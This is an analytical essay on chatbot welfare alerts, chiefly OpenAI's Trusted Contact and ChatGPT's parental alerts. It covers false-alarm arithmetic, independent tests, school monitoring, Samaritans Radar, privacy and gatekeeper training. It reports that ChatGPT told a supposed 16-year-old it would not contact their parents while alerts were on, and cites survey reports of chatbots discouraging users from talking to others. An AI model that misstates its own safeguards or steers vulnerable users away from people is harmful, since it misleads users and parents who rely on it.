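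| One week, 1,000,000 enrolled users (assumed) | People with explicit signs | Everyone else | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled (0.15% is OpenAI's estimate) | 1,500 | 998,500 | |
| Detector flags them (assumed: 80% and 0.1%) | 1,200 | about 1,000 | 55% |
| Reviewers send an alert (assumed: 90% and 20%) | 1,080 | about 200 | 84% |
| No alert | 420 | about 998,300 | |

The detector wrongly flags only one person in a thousand, yet nearly half of its flags are wrong because people without explicit signs far outnumber those with them. Reviewers dismiss many of the wrong flags and send about 1,280 alerts, 84% of which are right. But 420 people with explicit signs get no alert, 300 because the detector missed them and 120 because a reviewer dismissed the flag. The 420 doesn't include anyone who was planning suicide and didn't tell the chatbot.

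With a million contacts and 1,280 alerts a week, a contact would get an alert about once every 15 years on average. But someone who talks about suicide one week may well do so the next, so a few contacts would get many alerts and most would never get one. If the 200 weekly false alarms all went to different contacts, about 1% of contacts would get one in a given year.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the false-positive rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 11,200 conversations a week instead of 2,200, and the share of correct alerts would fall from 84% to 35%. If people who enrol were a fifth as likely as other users to show these signs, that share would fall from 84% to 52%, even with the same detector and reviewers.

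### How sure to be before sending

Suppose that missing a crisis is *k* times as bad as sending a false alarm, and that *p* is the chance that the person really is at risk. Staying silent has an expected cost of *k* × *p*, and sending an alert has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Sending is better whenever

*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

If a missed crisis is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should send an alert whenever the chance of a crisis is above 10%. Because 10% is the minimum for any alert rather than the average, most alerts could still be correct.

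However, the rule assumes that an alert averts the harm, and nobody has shown that. If an alert helps in only one case in five, the nine shrinks to 1.8 and the threshold rises to about 36%. False alarms can also lead to missed crises later, because a user whose friend has had a needless fright may turn the alerts off or stop telling the chatbot anything. A threshold well under 50% still seems right to me if the first message is only a gentle request for a phone call, but it would be much too low for sending the police.

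### Why a correct alert doesn't predict an attempt

In the worked example, an alert is correct if the person really did show explicit signs of suicidal planning, whether or not they would have gone on to attempt suicide, which is far harder to predict.

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms tried to predict who would die by suicide or need hospital treatment for self-harm. In the pooled results, they flagged 45% to 82% of the people who went on to have the predicted outcome, and 5% to 9% of those who did not. Only 6% to 17% of the people flagged as high risk went on to have the predicted outcome. The algorithms did no better than the older questionnaires that clinicians use to score risk, which had a poor record.

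Spittal's team also calculated what would happen if a hospital or health service used a typical algorithm on different groups of people. The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate:

odds after a flag = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Spittal and colleagues considered an algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the pooled results. About 0.1% of the people it flagged in the general population would die by suicide within a year, compared with 0.01% of that population overall, so 999 out of every 1,000 people flagged would not. Among patients who have just left hospital after treatment for self-harm, about 16% need treatment for it again within a year, and this rises to 66% among those flagged. The algorithm is equally good in both groups, but a flag is much more likely to be correct in the second because the outcome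 is more common there. For the same reason, Spittal and colleagues distrusted studies that had compared equal numbers of people with and without the outcome, since this makes almost any algorithm look good. They judged most of the studies they reviewed to be at high or unclear risk of bias.

These results apply only in part to AI welfare alerts. Most of the algorithms looked for patterns in health records, often to predict something months away, whereas ChatGPT's detector assesses what someone is saying now. Recognising that a person has described a plan is much easier than predicting what they will do. The worked example's likelihood ratio of 800 would be absurdly high for predicting suicide but is conceivable for recognising talk of it. Someone who describes a plan is also at far higher risk than the general population, so the 0.1% figure would be far too low for them. Even so, OpenAI has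 published nothing on what happens to people after a correct alert, and the research on prediction gives little reason to think anyone could forecast it reliably.

Spittal and colleagues concluded that clinicians shouldn't use these algorithms to decide who gets treatment, and should instead ask every patient treated for self-harm what they need. Similarly, a contact can reasonably ring to ask how a friend is doing without first working out whether the friend will attempt suicide. If the friend is still alive and fairly well a month later, the alert wasn't necessarily a false alarm.

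### Testing ChatGPT's parental alerts

The fullest independent evidence on missed crises comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media. Between July and September 2026, its staff posed as teenagers and sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts on subjects from homework to suicide. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October, rated the chatbot an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s, partly because of its parental alerts.

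In one experiment, testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, gave teenage ages and linked each account to a parent's. They divided the accounts equally among four fictional teenagers, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. Each conversation lasted a fixed time, from under five minutes to an hour, and was explicit from the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert. On one linked account with alerts switched on, ChatGPT told the supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact their parents.

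The Institute received four alerts during longer tests of how ChatGPT replies to teenagers in difficulty. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from an account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 541 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. The parent account received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure.

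After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a different 13-year-old's account, including 251 that the psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource. Again the parent account received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. Both arrived within an hour of testing on those subjects, down from three days. But neither alert said when the conversation had happened, so a parent couldn't have known how recent it was. ChatGPT also didn't repeat either alert when the testers kept raising the same subjects.

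Two alerts from 251 prompts don't show that ChatGPT misses over 99% of crises, because one alert can cover many prompts from the same conversation. The psychiatrists were judging whether ChatGPT should mention a source of help, which has a lower threshold than contacting a parent. The prompts also covered conditions such as psychosis and mania, for which OpenAI doesn't offer parental alerts.

### OpenAI's reply and the limits of the tests

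An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the tests did not "accurately reflect" how the safeguards work, and that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", in a story carried by Geo News as *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), an OpenAI representative said that this activation delay happens only once, when a parent asks to link to a teenager's account. OpenAI first checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a child to the wrong adult, which can take several hours. After that, the company has committed to sending alerts in under an hour.

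The identity check is a good reason for a delay, but parents need to know about the delay. The Institute reports that OpenAI mentioned a wait of about three hours only when reviewing a draft of the assessment, and later added the requirement to a help page. OpenAI now tells parents that it may take "up to a few hours" after linking before alerts can go out. It also warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may not identify every concern.

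The Institute checked its records and stood by its findings. Testers had linked some of the new accounts for less than three hours and others for longer, and none had produced an alert. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, written for the Institute, Fowler (2026) reported failures "well beyond that window". The Institute doesn't say how many accounts were in each group, but even a few accounts linked for long enough would be informative. Suppose that only three of the accounts about suicide or self-harm met that condition. If ChatGPT caught 72% of cases, as in the worked example, the chance of it missing all three would be about 2%. The true chance is probably higher, since accounts that follow the same script are likely to fail together, but the result would still be worrying.

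The linking delay might explain the alert that took three hours, if the testers began soon after linking the accounts, but it can't explain the one that arrived three days late.

The Institute infers that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious a single conversation is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could describe a crisis for the first time without anyone being alerted. The evidence is thin, consisting of four alerts on two accounts. The later suicide alert also fits the inference poorly. The Institute dates the test behind it to 28 August, three days after that round of testing began, so the account had days of history rather than weeks, unless testers had already been using it. Alternatively, OpenAI's reviewers may have seen some of the conversations and decided they weren't real, since scripted messages from an invented teenager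 might look odd to an experienced reader.

The testing had other limits. The Institute ran its two rounds one after the other, so changes to the underlying model could explain differences between them. All the test accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the testers didn't try voice conversations. OpenAI's alerts about eating disorders went live only on 10 September, so any earlier test of them was bound to fail. The summary page for the same work, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, discloses industry funding, including from makers of some products the Institute evaluates, but the Institute says it has full editorial independence.

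The Institute didn't test Trusted Contact. OpenAI says the feature builds on its parental alerts, so the two may share some weaknesses, but the company could have set a different threshold for adults. Trusted Contact would be easier to test because adult users get advance notice of an alert. If a tester saw the notice but their contact heard nothing, the tester would know that the detector had worked and the alert had failed at a later step.

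OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing its own figures. In August, the Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* had listed what parents didn't know, including how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took to arrive and how often the system failed to send one. The Institute's tests give only a rough idea of the last two.

### False alarms from school monitoring

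American schools have had this problem for longer, mostly with false alarms. Thousands of school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they may hurt themselves or others. The companies don't publish their false-alarm rates, so the public learns them only when a school keeps its own records.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reported an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 incidents that the monitoring software Gaggle flagged over ten months in the Lawrence, Kansas, school district. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 set off by homework, which puts the positive predictive value at a little over a third. One student said that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental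 health". Officials also said that the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and some officials would accept two false alarms for every real concern.

*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, in one year, roughly 10% of the district's enrolment. One was a girl who had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counsellor at another school in the district defended such alerts because they gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know.

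That defence doesn't work as well for Trusted Contact. A counsellor can see a student after a false alarm during the school day, as part of her job, whereas a friend already knows the person and may spend the night worrying. Gaggle's figures also don't transfer directly, because Gaggle looks for violence and nudity as well and scans schoolwork, while an AI welfare alert begins with a conversation the user chose to have. But people also ask chatbots for help with essays and short stories, so OpenAI's detector has to handle the same kinds of innocent text.

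Lurye reports that the school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of those children may have badly needed urgent care, but for any who didn't, the false alarm did far more harm than an awkward phone call would have.

### One severe statement or a pattern

A service can send an alert after a single alarming statement, or wait until several conversations raise the same concern. Acting on one statement is faster, and it is the only way to catch someone who mentions suicide once. It also sends the contact more false alarms, because a single message may be a joke, a song lyric or a line from a novel.

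Waiting for a pattern should spare the contact some false alarms, and it can reveal a risk that no single message shows. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses in its own replies when there is a serious concern. In OpenAI's internal tests, which were designed to be difficult, the new methods improved safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 39% when the risk emerged across several conversations. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but a mistake in an old note could still affect how the system interprets a new message. OpenAI doesn't say whether the summaries play any part in alerts.

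If alerts depend on a pattern, the contact hears nothing about a first disclosure and may take the silence as good news. The best rule is probably to send an alert after a single clear statement that someone intends to act soon, but to send one for vaguer remarks only if they build up.

### Human review or an immediate message

In the worked example, sending an alert for every flag would mean about 2,200 alerts a week, compared with 1,280 after review. Review prevents about 800 false alarms and loses 120 correct alerts, or nearly seven false alarms for each correct alert. By the rule above, review is worthwhile if missing a crisis is five times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is nine times as bad.

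The trade-off between false alarms and missed crises depends on how accurate the reviewers are, and OpenAI has published no figures on that. When it asked clinicians to rate ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were rating the replies, not the users' risk, but their disagreement suggests that trained people can read the same conversation quite differently.

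Review also takes time, even if OpenAI meets its target of under an hour. The Institute says that when it tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. Those apps are much smaller than ChatGPT, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it shows that a faster response is possible. OpenAI could send alerts immediately for the most explicit statements and review the rest. It could also send every alert immediately and follow up if a reviewer disagreed, but that seems worse because the contact would already have been frightened and the user would have lost their privacy needlessly.

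I would keep human review for most alerts. A contact who has had several false alarms may respond slowly to a real one, and reviewers are the main protection against that.

### Whether to repeat an alert

Someone may discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week for two months. If ChatGPT sends an alert each week, the contact gets eight messages about a situation they already know about after the first, which can wear them down. If it sends only the first alert, the contact may take the lack of further alerts as a sign that things have improved.

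The less often the system catches a crisis, the less a contact should be reassured by getting no alert. Suppose a worried friend thinks there is a 20% chance that the person will discuss plans for suicide with ChatGPT this week. If the system catches 72% of such cases, a week without an alert lowers the chance to about 7%. If it catches only 10%, the chance falls only to 18%. The Institute's tests make it hard to rule out a rate as low as 10%, so a worried friend should ring the person even if no alert comes.

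A sensible compromise is to send a second alert if the contact hasn't opened the first, or if a reviewer thinks the danger has clearly increased. The message should state this rule, so that the contact knows what it means if no second alert arrives. It should also give the time of the conversation, as the Institute recommends. That would reveal almost nothing more about what the person said, and the contact would know whether the conversation took place in the past hour or three days ago.

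## What the alert reveals and how it can strain the relationship

A friend who receives an AI welfare alert learns something that the person at risk may have told only a chatbot. The company has to decide how much of the conversation to share and how much say to give that person. OpenAI's message is brief, which protects the user's privacy but leaves the contact to guess how bad things are, what led to the conversation and whether the system misread a joke.

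### What goes into the message

OpenAI could ask the contact to check in without giving a reason. This would keep the person's secret, but a busy friend might leave the call until the weekend, or call and talk only about other things. A contact who reads the word "suicide" knows why the call matters and what to ask about, but the person at risk loses control over how the friend finds out. Giving the reason still seems right, because an alert is of little use if a friend can comfortably ignore it.

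OpenAI's advice to contacts partly undoes this. It suggests that after an alert they can "keep the conversation general to start", perhaps by remarking that the person hasn't seemed like themselves lately. But ChatGPT has already warned the person that it may notify the friend, so vague concern could sound evasive. If the friend hadn't noticed anything wrong, the remark would also be untrue. It would be more honest to mention the alert and then ask plainly about suicide, as OpenAI advises anyone who is worried to do.

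The Youth AI Safety Institute wants alerts to include the time of the conversation, which reveals less than any other detail an alert could add. At worst, the friend learns that the person was awake at four in the morning.

Quoting the conversation in an alert would help the contact most, but it would also harm the person most. A friend might recognise a song lyric or a running joke that a reviewer had taken seriously, and could tell a passing thought from a plan. But the conversation may be about the friend. The quotation could also expose other people who never agreed to anything, for example by revealing a partner's affair or a sister's illness. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) notes this second problem for chatbot conversations in general.

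Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI* that Meta's alerts, like OpenAI's, leave out the user's exact words. Meta's tool that shows parents their teenager's topics also omits the exact words. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, the tool lists up to ten topics from the past week, and the teenager can see the same list.

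OpenAI could also describe the level of concern without quoting anything. In the most urgent cases, the alert could include an extra line such as "they mentioned acting soon", so that the friend knows to call immediately. But contacts might be reassured when the line is missing, even though the reviewer could have misjudged the conversation. OpenAI should test how contacts interpret such a line before adding it.

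### What the person at risk can control

ChatGPT notifies Trusted Contact users before a review, so the contact doesn't have to be the one to reveal that they know. Someone determined to hide how they feel could use the time before the contact is alerted to prepare an explanation. But without notice, the user would find out from their friend, which could damage their trust in both the friend and ChatGPT.

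ChatGPT notifies the user only that it *may* alert the contact, and OpenAI describes no later message confirming whether it did. When the friend next asks "How are you?", the user may wonder whether an alert prompted the question. ChatGPT could remove this doubt, without any loss to the friend, by showing the user the exact alert when it goes out.

OpenAI's instructions also don't mention a way for the user to add a note. A note could ask the friend to text instead of ringing, or not to tell the user's mother. But a user in danger could write "ignore this, it's a mistake", and most friends would want to believe it. The safest time to write the note is during setup, when the user is calm. ChatGPT could then attach it to any later alert.

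The hardest choice is whether to let users cancel an alert before it goes out. A cancel button would prevent some false alarms, but the people who most need help might be the most likely to press it. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health concerns who had used a chatbot for emotional support. Participants ranked six possible chatbot replies to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. Three involved crisis resources or a handoff to a human, and three involved staying in the conversation.

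The researchers subtracted one group's average rank from the other's, so that a positive score meant a preference for resources or a handoff. People with no suicidal ideation in the past year averaged +1.30, those with any ideation +0.54, and those with two or more markers of risk +0.07, close to no preference. Participants ranked imaginary replies, not an alert to a friend they had chosen, but the trend is a good reason to be wary of a cancel button.

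A better option would be to let the user reply to the notice and have the reviewer read the reply. A playwright could explain that the alarming passage was dialogue. A person in danger could lie, but the reviewer could compare the explanation with the conversation.

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans had to settle most of these questions in 2014 and got several wrong. On 29 October, the charity launched Samaritans Radar, a free Twitter plug-in meant to give people a second chance to see a worrying tweet from a friend. It searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for certain words and phrases. The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears it could be used to troll* gives "help me" as an example. When the plug-in found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and asked if they were worried. Answering yes led to a page of guidance on how to offer support.

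According to the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, the app was monitoring more than 900,000 accounts by the next day. Samaritans had not asked or told the account holders. Account holders could opt out by sending the charity a direct message, as ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* explains, but only if they knew about the app.

Many of the objections came from people with mental health problems who used Twitter for support. They worried that people would censor their own tweets and lose a place where they could talk. They also pointed out that a bully could subscribe and receive an email whenever the target was struggling. TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* attributes much of the trouble to the assumption that followers are friends who wish the person well.

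Samaritans suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after its launch. The charity apologised a week later and closed the app permanently in March 2015. Its chief executive, Catherine Johnstone, conceded in a statement to Civil Society that Radar "was not the right online tool".

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote to Samaritans in December 2014, in a letter reproduced in the blog post Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). Samaritans had argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, and that it was not the data controller, the body legally responsible for the data. The ICO rejected both arguments. It reasoned that a tweet looks different when it arrives in an email from a respected suicide charity, and that few people would expect their tweets to trigger one. It also cited media figures suggesting that only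 4% of the alerts were genuine, and questioned whether a system with such a low success rate could be fair.

The ICO concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant with the Data Protection Act". However, it knew of no complaint showing that anyone had suffered damage or distress. Critics had good reasons for their fears, but the app closed before anyone could find out how often the harm they feared would occur.

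| | Samaritans Radar | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the recipient | Recipients choose themselves by subscribing | The user names one adult |
| Consent of the person monitored | None, though they could opt out | The user turns the feature on |
| Consent of the recipient | Signs up to receive alerts | Accepts an invitation |
| What the system reads | Public tweets | Private conversations with ChatGPT |
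| Check before sending | None | Human review |
| Warning to the person | None | A notice before the review |
| What the recipient sees | The tweet itself | The general reason, with no transcript |

Trusted Contact avoids the main objections to Radar, because strangers can't sign up for alerts about someone and only people the user names can become contacts. But it is more intrusive in that it draws on conversations nobody else was meant to read.

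Cheon and colleagues use contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum that helps explain the difference. Under this theory, sharing information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Those norms cover the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the conditions for passing it on. A change in any of these five needs its own justification.

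Radar turned a public remark into a charity's warning about someone's state of mind, without that person's agreement. Trusted Contact passes private information to a new recipient, and the main justification for this is that the user agreed in advance. That justification is weaker if the user did not understand what they were agreeing to. Someone who signed up in a hurry may not have realised that a reviewer could read their chats.

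### How friends and relatives react

Most research on disclosure is about people who chose to tell someone. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,074 people who had ever thought about suicide. About three-quarters had told somebody, most often a partner or a friend. Those who had told someone rated each disclosure from 1 (extremely harmful) to 5 (extremely helpful).

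On a five-point scale where 4 meant "somewhat helpful", people rated telling a partner 3.83 on average, a friend 3.78 and a parent 3.52. Telling a friend therefore typically went fairly well. Mental health professionals averaged 4.01, although people who had told both a professional and someone close to them rated the two about equally. Ratings for parents varied most. If the ratings followed a bell curve, which is only a rough fit for a five-point scale, about a fifth of the people who told a parent found it harmful, compared with about a tenth of those who told a friend.

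Alerts might go worse than the disclosures in the survey, because the people surveyed chose when and how to tell someone, and could stop or play it down if the other person looked alarmed. A Trusted Contact user chooses only who is told. But the contact gets some advice with the news, which most people told face to face do not.

Interviews show how much the reaction of friends and relatives matters. In *From emotion regulation to suicide-specific coping*, nine participants described confiding in people they trusted, hoping to feel seen, reassured or connected. Many of these disclosures came with shame and a fear of being a burden. People interviewed for *Understanding ambivalence in help-seeking for suicidal people* had attempted suicide, and some described their families and friends as judgemental and unresponsive. One recalled collapsing in frustration outside their home while two sisters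 and a brother watched and laughed.

A loving reaction can also cause strain. A friend who texts every morning, asks who the person is with and worries about each late reply may mean to be careful but leave the person feeling watched. The teenager in Undark's account withdrew when his parents watched him almost constantly. An adult may learn to say "fine" regardless of how they feel. The contact can reduce this risk by asking how often the person wants to hear from them and agreeing on when the daily messages will stop.

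The news may also spread beyond the chosen contact. OpenAI suggests that a contact who can't reach the person consider asking another trusted person to check on them. This is sensible in an emergency, but whoever is asked will want to know why, and the person at risk agreed only to the chosen contact being told.

There is much less evidence about what happens later. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that a harmful reaction can discourage people from telling anyone again, but they surveyed participants only once, so they couldn't test this. Nobody appears to have studied whether people regret an automated alert or hide more from the friend afterwards.

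### What chatbot users think about sharing

In published research, no one appears to have asked people how they would feel about a chatbot alerting a friend they had chosen. The closest research suggests that many would have mixed feelings, because they went to the chatbot partly to avoid involving the friend.

In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person, chosen by 62.4% of participants. Participants could choose several reasons, and 53.0% feared judgement or misunderstanding. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. This means many participants could have named a contact but were sparing that person. About a fifth feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that nobody would look after him if they went into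 hospital. An alert could have that result if the friend who received it called an ambulance.

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) is based on interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support. Thirteen said a main concern was unwanted sharing of their information with employers, insurers or other third parties, and they mentioned possible damage to careers and relationships. Cheon and colleagues cite a study in which whether people accepted such sharing depended on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. A company can ask for consent to an alert, but the alert has to identify the person to be useful.

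People may also be too pessimistic about how their friends would respond. Varadarajan and colleagues discuss experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how inconvenient helping would be. Those experiments didn't involve suicidal crises, but if someone in crisis makes the same mistake, an alert that leads to a kind phone call could correct it.

The gentlest way to involve a friend is for the user to contact them. Participants whose chatbots had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report that they had contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional help showed no such link. The suggestion may not have caused the contact, since people with good friends may get more suggestions to call them. Still, the finding supports ChatGPT's practice of encouraging users to reach out themselves before it alerts anyone.

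### Telling a teenager's parents

Teenagers usually have less say than adults in who finds out. The fiercest public argument about this concerns alerts for Instagram searches. These searches are not AI conversations, but Meta later modeled its chatbot alerts on the search alerts. In February 2026, Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) announced that Instagram would notify supervising parents if a teenager repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. The parent would see a full-screen explanation and could open expert advice on how to talk to their teenager about it. The alerts reached supervising parents worldwide in August. *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens’ suicide, self-harm searches* (Broderick, 2026) reports that they also covered Facebook searches by late October.

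The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, strongly criticized Instagram's alerts to parents. Molly Russell's family set up the charity in her memory after she died by suicide in 2017 at the age of 14. In the BBC's *Instagram to alert parents if teens search for self-harm and suicide content*, its chief executive, Andy Burrows, warned that "forced disclosures could do more harm than good" and would leave parents panicked and unprepared. Molly's father, Ian Russell, asked people to imagine getting such a message at work and said he didn't know how he would react. According to V2 Radio's *Instagram to notify parents if teens search for suicide content*, the foundation also said its research had found suicide and self-harm content still available on Instagram.

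Meta argues that parents can't help with something they don't know about. The company already blocks such searches and directs the teenager to helplines, and it presents the alert as an extra step for those who keep trying. It says it set the threshold at a few searches after studying search behaviour and consulting its suicide and self-harm advisers. It accepts that some alerts will be needless and that too many would make them less useful. SWGfL's *Instagram Releases Alerts for Parents When Teens Search for Self-Harm/ Suicide Terms* welcomed greater awareness for parents. When Meta extended the alerts to its chatbot in July, Larry Magid of the online safety group ConnectSafely argued in Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) that teenagers have a right to privacy, but parents need to know if a child may be in danger.

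The word "forced" is a little unfair, because Instagram's supervision setting requires consent from both the teenager and the parent, according to APH Networks' *Instagram Will Alert Parents if Teens Repeatedly Search for Self-Harm*. But Meta added the alerts to supervision that many families had already set up. It promised to notify both sides beforehand but didn't mention asking for consent again. A 15-year-old who had accepted supervision so that a parent could set time limits had not clearly agreed to the alerts.

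Burrows makes a stronger case about preparation. In the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, parents had the lowest and most varied ratings, although the participants were adults recalling disclosures they had chosen to make. The search alert may also be harder to interpret than one based on a conversation. Searches for the word "suicide" count towards an alert, so several made for a school essay might be enough to alert a parent.

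Even with these problems, silence isn't a better choice, since most parents would rather go through an upsetting false alarm than miss a real crisis. Meta could answer much of the criticism by giving parents the advice when they turn on supervision, before any alert. It could also tell the teenager each time it sends an alert, so that the parent doesn't have to explain how they know. Another adult would be a better contact for a teenager whose parents are the problem, but Meta's announcements don't mention that option.

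### Whether people will stop confiding in the AI

Critics of Radar predicted that people would censor themselves, and Schenck raised the same worry about Google's planned banner for children. Nobody appears to have measured whether alerts make chatbot users censor themselves.

The closest evidence comes from *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which asked 354 US adults who regularly used chatbots for emotional or social support how various privacy controls would change their willingness to use one. Being able to delete what they had said raised their willingness most, though many doubted that deletion would really work. Participants recognised that an extra login step would protect them, but it made them less willing to use the chatbot because it would get in the way when they were upset. So people may avoid a feature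 they know protects them. But the scenarios were imaginary, and none included an alert to a friend.

If some people do stop confiding, alerts could still do more good than harm. Suppose that a share *c* of users at risk stop mentioning suicide once alerts are on, and that the system catches 72% of the rest, as in the earlier worked example. Let *a* be the benefit of an alert, and *b* the benefit that the chatbot's own reply would have had for someone who now keeps quiet. Ignoring false alarms, alerts are worthwhile if

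*a* × 0.72 × (1 − *c*) > *b* × *c*

An alert needs to do only about 15% as much good as the chatbot's reply if 10% of people go quiet, but about 93% as much if 40% do.

It isn't clear how much good the replies do. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, about three-quarters of participants often found their conversations with AI helpful. But 54.0% said that a chatbot had at least once normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Among those with active suicidal thoughts, the figure was 66.7%. Someone who stopped having conversations like that might be no worse off, particularly if they talked to a friend instead.

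OpenAI could measure part of the effect with records it probably already has. Everyone whose conversation goes to review sees the notice, but an alert goes out in only some cases. If OpenAI assigns reviewers more or less at random, some borderline users will get a stricter reviewer than others. OpenAI could compare how often the two groups mention suicide to ChatGPT in the following months. Someone who stops mentioning it might have recovered, confided in the friend or moved to another chatbot, so OpenAI would also need to ask them. The comparison would still miss anyone who stopped mentioning suicide as soon as they turned the feature on.

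## What training does for lay helpers

A friend can agree to be a contact without having learned how to talk to someone about suicide. Short courses teach this, and researchers have evaluated them since the 1990s, though mostly with teachers and other gatekeepers. The courses make people feel much readier to help, but have a smaller effect on what they do afterwards. It is still unclear whether the courses help the person at risk.

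### What the courses teach

One of the best-known courses is QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), which Paul Quinnett developed in the United States in 1995. It takes one to two hours, in person or online. NREPP's *QPR Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention*, an entry in a former US government registry of prevention programmes, describes the content. The course covers suicide statistics, common myths and general warning signs. Learners are then taught to ask a person directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help, and refer them to somewhere that can provide it. The course includes a scripted role-play, and learners take home a booklet and a wallet card with reminders of the steps and details of local services.

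Mental Health First Aid, which began in Australia in 2000, is broader. It teaches the symptoms of various mental disorders and how to respond to the crises they can involve. As with physical first aid, the trained person helps until a professional takes over or the crisis passes.

Both courses assume that people who know more and feel more capable will step in, and that those they help will then get care and recover. A course could increase knowledge and confidence without leading to the rest. The evidence is easier to judge if we separate four results: what trained people know and how confident they feel, whether they help anyone, how the people they help are doing, and whether fewer people attempt suicide or die. Studies usually measure knowledge and confidence because a questionnaire at the end of the class is enough to do so.

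### Knowledge and confidence

The most informative trial of QPR, published in 2008 by the psychologist Peter Wyman and his colleagues, took place in 32 middle and high schools in Cobb County, Georgia. The researchers randomly chose half of the schools to start the training in January 2004, while the other half waited. *How Do School Staff Benefit from Gatekeeper Training in Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides by Wyman, Brown and colleagues with early results, reports that they enrolled a random sample of 342 staff, 60% of them teachers.

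The table shows the results about a year after training. An effect size is the difference between the trained and untrained groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. The last column converts this into the share of untrained staff who would score below the average trained person if scores followed a bell curve. With no effect, that share would be 50%.

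| Outcome, about one year after QPR | Effect size | Untrained staff below the average trained person |
|---|---|---|
| How much staff felt they knew | 1.32 | 91% |
| Confidence in the gatekeeper role | 1.22 | 89% |
| Knowing what help the school offered | 1.07 | 86% |
| Score on a 14-question test | 0.41 | 66% |
| Number of students asked about suicide (early figure) | 0.23 | Not meaningful, as most staff asked nobody |

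Staff's ratings of their own knowledge rose about three times as much as their test scores. The training may have reassured people who already knew a fair amount, which would be useful in itself. But the gap also means that people's own ratings are a poor guide to what they have learned.

The Dutch study *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training* included people more like those who receive AI welfare alerts. It followed 1,142 relatives, friends and other informal helpers, along with about 8,000 professionals such as teachers and healthcare workers. Participants rated their own knowledge and confidence much higher straight after the online course than before it. However, people who have just finished a course are likely to say they know more about its subject, and the study compared participants only with their own earlier ratings. It does at least show that an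 online course can reach friends and relatives in large numbers.

Even the gains in confidence are less certain than the table suggests. *Gatekeeper training for suicidal behaviors*, a 2019 systematic review, concluded that the effects on knowledge and confidence in randomised trials were still unclear, and rated every trial's quality as low or unclear. Newer trials often still use confidence as their main outcome. In *The Web-Based Recognise and Respond Gatekeeper Training Program*, Chakouch, Martin and colleagues (2025) aimed to test whether a new Australian online course built confidence at least as well as online QPR. Such a trial can help someone choose between the two courses, but it can't show that either one helps a person at risk.

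### Whether trained people go on to help

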